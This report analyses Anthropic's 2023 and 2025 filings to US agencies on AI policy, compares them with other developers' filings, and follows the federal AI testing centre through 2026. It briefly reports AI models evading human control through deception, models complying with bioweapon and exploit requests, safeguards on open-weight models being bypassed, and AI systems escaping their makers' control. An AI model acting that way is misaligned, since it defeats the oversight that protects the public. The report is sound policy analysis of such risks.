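# Anthropic's 2025 policy filings and what became of their frontier-risk content

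## The consultations, the filings and the change of government between them

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, writes to the US government when an agency asks the public for advice on AI policy, as its competitors do. In June 2023, under President Joe Biden, it asked for mandatory safeguards against dangerous AI systems. In March and April 2025, under President Donald Trump, it wrote mostly about national security, computer chips and electricity. This report examines what became of the material about catastrophe.

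Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, through either misuse or loss of control. In misuse, people use a model for destructive ends, for instance to help them make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. In loss of control, the system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Frontier-risk content is any passage in a filing that describes a catastrophic risk from the most capable models or asks for a measure against one.

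### Requests for information and the people who answer them

A request for information, or RFI, is a public notice in which a US agency invites anyone to answer questions before it makes policy. The notice appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with a deadline and an address for replies. Agencies also invite comments on rules they have already issued. A written reply to either kind of notice can be called a comment, a submission or a filing.

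Responding to these consultations is voluntary and open to everybody. In February 2025 the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited "the American people" to submit policy ideas. NITRD, the federal office for computing research that collected the replies, published 10,068 of them after removing duplicates and off-topic replies. Policy analysts tend to read the replies from organisations. Just Security, an online journal of law and security, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the organisations that responded, along with the Business Roundtable, the News/Media Alliance and think tanks such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

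A company's filing can reasonably be treated as evidence of its policy, because the company signs it and knows that the public will see it. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) required respondents to give their names and declare the document fit for public release. It also asked for only one response per institution, of at most 15 pages, so a company with many ideas had to choose among them. Anthropic has itself presented its filings as policy statements. In *Charting a path to AI accountability*, a summary of its 2023 comment, it wrote that the recommendations "capture some of Anthropic's core AI policy proposals". After the Trump administration released its plan, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission.

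Omissions are harder to interpret. A company writes a filing to persuade particular officials, so a missing demand may mean that the company has abandoned it, or only that it saw no use in raising it with those officials. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the filing, such as what the company was asking of Congress or the states in the same months.

### The 2023 request and Biden's executive order

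The earliest of the consultations opened on 13 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) asked how outsiders could get reliable evidence that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". Comments were due by 12 June, and NTIA planned to draw on them for a report on AI accountability.

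NTIA asked 34 questions under six headings: the purposes of audits and assessments, existing models for them in fields such as finance, the point in an AI system's supply chain where scrutiny should fall, the records developers should keep, the barriers to accountability, and the role of government policy. Most of the harms NTIA had in mind were familiar from earlier software. One question listed eight possible goals for accountability measures, beginning with preventing discrimination, misinformation and breaches of privacy. The notice did not mention biological weapons or systems that escape human control. The closest it came was a question about systemic and collective harms, whose examples included workplace safety, the democratic process and, last, "emergent risks".

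NTIA was far more direct about legal force. It asked whether accountability practices could have "meaningful impact in the absence of legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds". It asked whether the lack of a federal AI law was a barrier, what provisions such a law should include, and which agency should enforce it. It also asked what audits cost and whether some accountability mechanisms would unduly affect innovation and the competitiveness of American developers. A company could therefore propose binding rules in direct answer to NTIA's questions, but it had to raise catastrophic risk largely on its own initiative.

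By the autumn the government had brought it in. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety. It gave three examples of such tasks:

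- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The weapons and cyberattack examples are forms of misuse, and the evasion of human control is a form of loss of control. An American president had therefore put both branches of catastrophic risk into an official definition fifteen months before the White House asked for ideas in 2025.

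The order also imposed duties on developers of these models under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Secretary was to require them to report their training plans and how they protected model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (anyone who copies them has the model). Developers also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until official testing guidance existed, these results had to include those of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software exploits and the possibility of self-replication.

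Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The reporting provisions gave the government no power to halt a training run or block a release.

### The change of government and the two consultations of 2025

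Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It cancels 78 earlier actions, and the AI order is fifty-ninth on the list. The opening section justifies the cancellations with complaints about diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI.

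The administration set out its AI policy three days later in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order, which does not contain the word "safety", commits the United States "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to submit an action plan. They also had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might hinder the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it.

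The request for ideas followed on 6 February, with a deadline of 15 March. The National Science Foundation published it on behalf of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House's science office, and its framing came from the January orders. The plan was to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation", and the notice gives Biden's order as the example of a policy that had hampered innovation.

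The list of suggested topics was much wider than that framing. It covered:

- chips, data centres and energy
- model development, open-source development, and the use of AI by business and government
- explainability and assurance of model outputs, cybersecurity, and data privacy and security
- "risks, regulation and governance, technical and safety standards"
- national security and defence, export controls, and international collaboration
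- research, education and workforce, competition, intellectual property and procurement

The White House invited comment on risk and safety standards, among other subjects, and respondents could raise any other relevant topic. A company that left catastrophic risk out of its answer therefore cannot justify the omission by saying the topic was out of scope. But the notice names no specific danger and contains no questions like NTIA's about enforceable thresholds and a federal AI law. Respondents could describe a risk within the terms of the request, but asking for new legal obligations on developers meant arguing against its stated purpose.

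The other consultation of 2025 began under Biden. On 15 January, five days before he left office, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the Diffusion Rule. Export controls are legal limits on selling or sending goods abroad. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips and added a control on exporting the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. It was an "interim final rule", which takes legal effect while the agency is still collecting comments. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The Bureau "strongly encouraged" comments, which were due the same day.

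The Bureau asked for views on the rule's revisions and additions, which concerned chips, weights, licences and destinations. But it justified the rule in language close to that of catastrophic risk. Citing the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, it warned that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful offensive cyber operations, and assist in human rights violations such as mass surveillance. All of these are ways people could misuse a model.

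This docket drew far fewer comments, 67 according to the Federal Register's record of the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents chip makers, filed on 15 April. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the new leadership at Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) called the rule's requirements burdensome and promised a replacement later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, still published its comment on 14 May. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) discusses catastrophic AI risks and a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development, so commenters could raise the subject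 even in a docket about chip exports.

### Anthropic's filings and three ways to read them

Anthropic answered all three consultations. Its filings, with the public statements that went with them, are these:

- **June 2023:** comment to NTIA on AI accountability, which Anthropic summarised on its website in the week it was sent.
- **6 March 2025:** Anthropic (2025), a letter to OSTP on the AI Action Plan. Anthropic also posted an announcement of its recommendations. According to Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, it was among the first technology companies to make its response public.
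- **29 April 2025:** Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department two weeks before the rescission. The announcement, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), followed on 30 April.

OSTP issued one more request that year, on regulatory reform, with OSTP (2025) taking comments until 27 October.

One reading of the 2025 filings is that AI developers in general went quiet about safety after the government changed, but Anthropic kept discussing it in its filings. Testing this requires comparing them with the filings of OpenAI, Google and the other companies that answered the same White House request.

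Another interpretation is that Anthropic kept its warnings about risk but reworded them, because officials who wanted to hear about dominance and security would listen to a warning in those terms. A proposal that government test whether models can help people make biological weapons is a measure against catastrophic misuse whether it appears under "safety" or "national security". Loss of control is a harder case for this interpretation, because a model that defies its own developer fits less easily into a national security argument than terrorists and hostile states do.

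The third possibility is that Anthropic narrowed its position too. Testing this means comparing its 2025 filings with its own 2023 comment, and distinguishing descriptions of danger from binding demands. A binding demand is a request that the law oblige AI developers to do something, so asking the government to spend, study, build or encourage does not count. A company could describe biological weapons risk in detail in a filing without asking the law to require anything of it.

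These readings are at least partly compatible. Anthropic could have said more about risk than its rivals in March 2025, described that risk in national security terms, and asked for less than it did in 2023.

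## What the March 2025 submission to the White House said about risk

All three readings depend on the ten-page letter that Anthropic emailed to OSTP on 6 March 2025. In it, Anthropic endorsed the aim of maintaining American "dominance and leadership" in AI and grouped its proposals under the headings of national security and prosperity. Almost all the frontier-risk content is in the national security passages on testing AI models and protecting the laboratories that build them.

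### The forecast of "powerful AI"

Before proposing anything, Anthropic set out what it expected to happen. It used the term "powerful AI" for systems well beyond those of early 2025, with four properties:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering
- the ability to use every interface open to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet
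- the ability to reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when necessary
- the ability to act in the physical world by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools

Anthropic suggested picturing such a system as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and referred officials to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

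Anthropic predicted the arrival of powerful AI with varying confidence. The first page of the letter says it will arrive "during this Administration", which means before January 2029. The second page says such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its public announcement of the letter, Anthropic said more firmly that it expected them in late 2026 or early 2027. As of December 2026, the forecast looks plausible but has not yet come true. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they do not yet match top experts across most disciplines.

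The definition covers what a system can do but not how it might go wrong. Anthropic compared a system that works alone for weeks to "a highly capable employee" who asks for feedback, so the autonomy it described was cooperative. The next passage is titled "Taking the opportunities and risks of powerful AI seriously", but Anthropic named no specific risk there. It wrote only that the economic and security implications would be "tremendous" and that the government should prepare ambitious policies. It described specific dangers in the section on testing.

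### The case for government testing

Anthropic wanted the federal government to be able to quickly assess any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic, "for potential national security uses and misuses". A test of whether a model can find software flaws is useful both to an agency that fears an attack and to one that might want to use the model itself.

Anthropic expected dramatic advances in AI capabilities over the following two to four years, particularly in areas relevant to biological weapons and cyberattack. In support, it cited the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, a scientific review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It also offered two pieces of its own evidence, both about biology, but gave no test result for cyberattack.

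The first piece of evidence concerned Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. Anthropic reported "concerning improvements in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development". It had found these in internal tests, and wrote that voluntary exercises with the American and British government AI institutes had validated them. Anthropic gave no figures in the letter and did not specify which "aspects" it meant or how close the model had come to being useful to someone making a weapon. For details, it pointed to the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests. For the joint exercises, it cited the June 2024 announcement of an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

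The other evidence came from DeepSeek R1, a model that a Chinese company had released for anyone to download. Anthropic tested it and found that it answered most questions about turning biological agents into weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic also wrote that DeepSeek did not itself show capabilities directly relevant to national security, so the problem was R1's willingness to answer.

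Claude was becoming more capable in a dangerous field, while R1 was less capable but hardly refused anything. Together, the two findings suggest that a future model could have Claude's ability and R1's compliance, and nobody could withdraw it once its developer had posted the weights online. Anthropic did not spell out that combination, but it did argue that the government must be able to check models "released onto the open internet". Both findings came from the company's own tests. The one about Claude is somewhat more credible because a company has little commercial reason to tell the White House that its newest product is getting better at helping with weapons, whereas the one about R1 concerned a competitor.

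Four recommendations follow:

- Preserve the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and build on the agreements it had signed with Anthropic and other American companies.
- Direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that houses AISI, to develop national security evaluations and a protocol for systematic testing, in consultation with the intelligence and defence agencies and in partnership with developers.
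- Make sure the government has the classified cloud services and on-site computers that thorough testing requires.
- Build a federal team with expertise in both AI and national security to analyse vulnerabilities and assess systems already in use.

Each of these is a job for the government, but one sentence in the same section concerns a legal duty on companies. Anthropic wrote that the law should make developers, itself included, test their models for "critical national security risks" if evidence shows that AI poses such risks. It added that the government must first develop the ability to produce and weigh such evidence. At this stage, Anthropic was therefore asking only for the means to decide on a testing law. A footnote cites *The case for targeted regulation*, an earlier statement of Anthropic's views on the subject.

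Anthropic did not explain how much evidence would be enough, who would judge it, or what should happen to a model that did badly on a required test. It also did not say whether the improvement in Claude that it reported in the next paragraph already counted. Its order of steps is defensible because lawmakers have good reason not to rely on a company's own tests. But without a standard of evidence, officials could delay the requirement indefinitely while following Anthropic's advice.

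Compulsory testing would have changed little for Anthropic, as Jones noted on the day of the filing. The company had already voluntarily submitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the American and British institutes, and OpenAI had agreed to similar tests.

### Laboratory security and "highly agentic models"

Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on AI chips and certain model weights, then discussed the risk of model theft. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, so limiting chip sales can hold a rival back. But a country that steals the trained weights gets the model without needing the chips to train it. Anthropic warned that the theft of "even a single frontier model" could significantly harm the whole system of export controls.

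Much of Anthropic's proposed remedy was closer cooperation between AI laboratories and intelligence agencies. It asked for classified and unclassified channels for exchanging warnings, modeled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that operators of critical infrastructure use to tell one another about threats. The warnings would cover attempts to break into laboratories and malicious use of the models, especially by foreign actors. Anthropic also wanted the agencies to make adversaries' AI development a top intelligence priority, monitor it with AI companies and close allies, and speed up security clearances for company staff.

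Under Anthropic's proposal, NIST would write physical and cyber security standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI models, and standards for confidential computing, which keeps model weights and user data encrypted even while a processor is working on them. Anthropic proposed "meaningful incentives" in the form of security conditions on the AI systems that federal agencies buy, rather than asking the government to impose the standards on every laboratory.

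In the last item on the list, Anthropic asked the administration to have the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence study what security requirements might become appropriate to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". An agentic model carries out long tasks through its own actions, such as writing and running software, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions.

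The letter comes closest to discussing loss of control in its proposed study, where Anthropic named control separately from security and so probably meant more than preventing theft. But "control" can also mean a developer's continued possession of its model, and that sense fits the context better. The rest of the section is about theft and misuse, and it closes with a warning about "bad actors" who would misappropriate American technology. Unlike Biden's order, the letter never describes a model that deceives its developers or resists correction. An official who already worried about loss of control would have recognised the subject in the proposed study, but others would probably have taken it for another precaution against spies.

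### Prosperity and the plea for disclosure

The second half of the letter contains little about catastrophe. Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. It wanted the government to identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and to equip those employees with AI. For national security purposes, this proposal drew on a memorandum that Biden issued in October 2024. Anthropic also suggested that the Census Bureau ask about AI use in its surveys and that officials examine how AI might change the tax base.

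Anthropic returned to what AI companies should do about their own models only in the conclusion. It said it was "essential" that the administration find ways to "encourage" companies to share more about how they develop and test models and how they prevent theft. It hoped companies would agree on a common standard of disclosure, which would give officials the information they needed during years it expected to be "pivotal".

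Disclosure of this sort is a measure against catastrophic risk, because outsiders cannot judge precautions that are kept secret. But the proposal lacked detail. Anthropic did not list what companies should publish, name an agency to receive the information or suggest any consequence for a company that published nothing. It also left the idea out of its bulleted recommendations.

Anthropic's shorter public announcement omitted the disclosure plea, the conditional sentence about required testing, and the study of agentic models. It did mention the company's past advocacy of responsible scaling policies, which the letter does not discuss. Under such a policy, a company commits itself to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Axios reported on 6 March that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark planned to meet administration officials and congressional Republicans the following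 week, and wanted to emphasise export controls and a strong stance against China.

### What became of the AI Safety Institute

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He then said CAISI would ensure that AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory and saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

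CAISI's remit nonetheless resembled Anthropic's request. CAISI would evaluate American and foreign systems, lead unclassified tests for capabilities that might threaten national security, and develop its methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. Its agreements with developers would be voluntary. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", all forms of misuse. The remit covers "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI systems. CAISI was also told to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a diplomatic task that Anthropic had not proposed.

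By the spring of 2026, CAISI was doing much of the testing that Anthropic had described. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine models before their release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so evaluators can measure capabilities even where the public version would refuse. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the partnerships Anthropic and OpenAI had begun in 2024 were still in place, in renegotiated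 form.

CAISI also ran a test much like Anthropic's test of DeepSeek R1. On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed 22 days later, rates the model's hacking abilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. CAISI warned that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards anyway. Anthropic had considered R1 compliant but not especially capable in 2025, whereas GLM-5.2 was both compliant and capable, at least in hacking.

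CAISI's standing within the government was much weaker than its technical record. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The administration later imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have run tests only days beforehand, and the results had little influence on the decision. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, according to Transformer. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

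In June 2026 officials also told the centre to pause public reports of its model reviews while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Under that order, companies may voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. The GLM-5.2 assessment still came out in July. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. More than a month later it still had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

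By late October 2026 the administration had renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the June 2025 remit almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the centre had no permanent leader, received $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics influence the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring more prominence and money.

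The centre has continued some of its technical work in public. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). On 24 November, the centre invited comments, due by 22 February 2027, on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much more someone can do with a model than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft. Better measurements would fill the gap in Anthropic's statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reported an improvement without indicating how much practical difference it made. NIST also lists new practices from the centre for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. These may come closer to addressing loss of control than the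 2025 remit did, because a model still in training has no public users to misuse it.

No law requires any of this testing. Transformer pointed out in July 2026 that neither AI companies nor the rest of the government has to act on the centre's findings. By then, a House committee had considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, ABC News reported. The administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

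## The view that Anthropic was the exception among AI developers

On one view, Anthropic's request for government testing is notable because other AI developers proposed little like it. In this account, those developers spoke openly about danger in 2023 and dropped the subject when the government changed, while Anthropic kept raising it. This view combines a claim about change over time with a claim about how companies differed in a single month, and the evidence for the difference is much stronger than the evidence for the change.

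### OpenAI in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI is the clearest case of a decline. Like Anthropic, it answered NTIA's 2023 request on AI accountability. Most of OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) describes the company's own practices, such as publishing a document on the risks of each new system and recruiting outsiders to attack its models before release. In the last part, OpenAI supported "registration and licensing requirements for future generations of the most highly capable foundation models", on the grounds that such models might threaten public safety.

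OpenAI sketched a system in which developers would disclose and register training runs that they expected to produce highly capable models, to give policymakers advance notice. A developer might need a licence to build a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licence holders could have to assess the risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security. Licensing the companies that provide the computing power would help with enforcement. OpenAI pointed out that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

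These are calls for binding rules, though hedged. OpenAI wrote that developers "could be required" to get a licence, acknowledged many open questions about the design, and wanted any new rules to let all companies compete. It also addressed both branches of catastrophic risk, writing that more advanced models would pose more severe risks, particularly if a malicious actor directed them or if a model was "not properly aligned with human values".

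When OpenAI (2025) wrote to OSTP on 13 March 2025, it no longer proposed registration or licensing. Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs, signed the submission, which ran to the maximum of 15 pages. OpenAI now proposed that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Participants would get protection from liability, including exemption from state regulations "that focus on frontier model security". It gave the example of SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm.

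In under two years, OpenAI went from suggesting that the law require frontier developers to take precautions to suggesting that the federal government stop states from requiring them. OpenAI still needed one federal law, since it conceded in a footnote to its submission that only Congress can override the states, although Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, wrote that it no longer wanted federal legislation. Meyer also noted that most of the top AI companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for government testing under Biden. OpenAI was therefore asking for legal protection in return for testing it had already promised to do.

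The descriptions of danger also shrank. OpenAI mentioned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats once, in brackets, as an example of the risks that frontier models make worse. It wrote nothing about models not aligned with human values. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* criticised OpenAI's five-page introduction for not mentioning AI risks once. That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did warn there about Chinese AI. It wrote that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that those models more readily explained identity fraud and intellectual property theft. Anthropic had also examined a DeepSeek model, but had asked it about biological weapons.

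According to Transformer, an OpenAI employee who posts online as Roon defended the submission by saying that the company was fitting its message to its audience and had to work out what the White House would be receptive to. That may well be true, and it makes the filing poor evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed about the danger. But it does not explain the change in policy, because OpenAI could have kept quiet about licensing without asking for protection from state safety laws.

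OpenAI's priorities looked similar in the autumn. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) responded to OSTP's request on regulatory reform. It wrote mostly about electricity, which it called "a strategic asset", and put frontier AI and national security last among its four requests.

### Whether other developers went quiet too

Meta, which gives away the weights of its Llama models, does not fit the story of a decline well. In a submission to NTIA ten months before Trump took office, Meta (2024) called open source "the foundation of U.S. innovation and global technological leadership". In March 2025 it told the White House that open models were essential to beating China and ensuring American dominance, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. This was the same argument in wording that better suited the new administration. Platformer observed that both Meta and OpenAI were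 using DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek became well known.

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), Google complained that AI policymaking had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", and it welcomed the change beginning under Trump. This shows what Google thought of the previous government's policy, but it is not evidence that Google had once asked for tougher rules itself.

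Microsoft's 2025 filing does not read like a retreat either. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School study of the replies to the White House, reports that Microsoft argued people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and called properly funding NIST "vital". Microsoft favoured regulation that varies with the risk and builds on existing law. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that it also supported laws against deepfake fraud. Those laws would bind fraudsters rather than the developers of frontier models, so they would not address catastrophic risk, but Microsoft's support for them shows that it felt able to ask this administration for new law.

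The evidence for an industry-wide decline therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. Its reversal is important because it was the best-known AI developer in both years. But some of the change may reflect a difference in the questions, since NTIA asked about enforceable rules in 2023 and the White House asked how to avoid burdensome ones in 2025.

### How the March 2025 filings differed

Comparing filings from a single month is fairer, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all answered the same notice under the same page limit. They disagreed most sharply about law.

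OpenAI, Google and Meta each wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, which Anthropic did not ask for. OpenAI cited a count of 781 AI-related state bills introduced that year. Google was most concerned about state laws "that affect frontier AI models", which are the laws most likely to deal with catastrophe. It wanted a single national framework for such models, focused on national security, but did not describe what it would require of developers. Carvão and colleagues report that Meta complained of an unworkable tangle of state rules.

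Anthropic also did not ask for protection from liability. OpenAI wanted it for companies that joined its voluntary scheme. Google wanted a general principle that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". It argued that whoever has most control over a step in an AI system's life should answer for that step, and that the business deploying a model usually knows more about its use than the original developer. This is sensible enough for a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, but it works less well for biological weapons, because the developer decides what a model learns and which requests it refuses, and a lawsuit will not deter a person planning an attack. Platformer objected that Google did not want to be held responsible if someone used a future version of its Gemini model to create a novel pathogen.

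The companies were closer on testing. Google proposed that the Commerce Department and NIST create "voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks". It also wanted countries to adopt a norm of "home government" testing, under which a developer works with its own government on a narrow set of scientific assessments and other countries accept the results. That would spare Google repeated tests abroad and give the American government a standing role in examining the most capable American models. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as a single entry point to government, with testing facilities on secure federal premises. Anthropic wanted much the same work from the same agencies, but it also accepted that, if evidence of critical risk emerged, the law should require developers to test.

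Anthropic also presented evidence, which its rivals did not. It told the White House that its newest model was getting better at tasks relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI and Google reported no findings about the dangers of their own products. Their submissions mentioned CBRN risks but included nothing to show that any American model had moved closer to posing one.

Counting words does not capture this. Platformer counted a single use of "safety" in each of the OpenAI and Google filings and none in Meta's. The count is right for Google, but OpenAI used the word three times: once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a passage about foreign regulators and standards bodies. By Platformer's own account, Anthropic used it only in the institute's name. On this measure Anthropic was no exception at all, although Platformer still judged that it alone was trying to engage the administration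 on AI risks. (The column's author disclosed having a partner who works at Anthropic.)

Transformer ranked the filings in the same order without counting anything. It considered Google's filing weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's weaker still, with an "utterly shameless" tone. But it praised Anthropic only faintly, writing that the company had encouraged the government to take some steps against the risks, "though nothing particularly stringent".

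Anthropic stood out among AI developers, but some respondents outside the industry went further, proposing measures it had not asked for. Just Security reports that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted the government to run realistic simulations of AI-driven attacks and require developers to respond to them. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies.

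Some of the differences, such as those over export controls, also have a commercial explanation. According to Meyer, Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip sales to countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier, and Google disliked the rule altogether. Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing around the world, which the rule made harder. Meta, which releases open models, opposed export controls on them. Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells no chips, so the restrictions it recommended would have cost it comparatively little, though this does not make its concern about risk insincere.

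### The Harvard study

The most systematic support for the view comes from a June 2025 working paper by Carvão and colleagues. They read 45 responses closely, including those of 16 large technology companies, and used a language model to sort the full set of 10,068. The model discarded 485 as too vague, off-topic or unserious. After some manual corrections, 9,583 remained, of which 16 came from the large companies, 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else.

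The model gave most comments two labels, a primary and a secondary, from a list of six "worldviews":

- accelerationists, who want speed and little regulation
- responsible AI advocates, concerned with fairness, transparency and accountability
- open AI innovators, who favour open models and shared data
- safety advocates, who give priority to long-term and catastrophic risks
- public interest AI, concerned with rights and public welfare
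- national security hawks, who regard AI as a strategic asset

The paper describes safety advocacy as "largely absent" from the industry's position, with Anthropic "a notable exception". It places OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the accelerationists and Microsoft and IBM among the responsible AI advocates. Investors were the most hostile to regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear".

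The reliability figures give only limited assurance about the final labels. Before the full run, the authors compared labels from two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models agreed about 99% of the time on what kind of organisation had written a comment and about 85% of the time on its worldview, but they could both have been wrong where they agreed. The authors then rewrote the instructions to deal with ambiguous cases and used Gemini alone because it was cheaper, so the 85% does not describe the final labels. These problems hardly affect the finding about Anthropic, since the authors had read all 16 large companies' responses themselves, but they matter more for the thousands of comments from the public.

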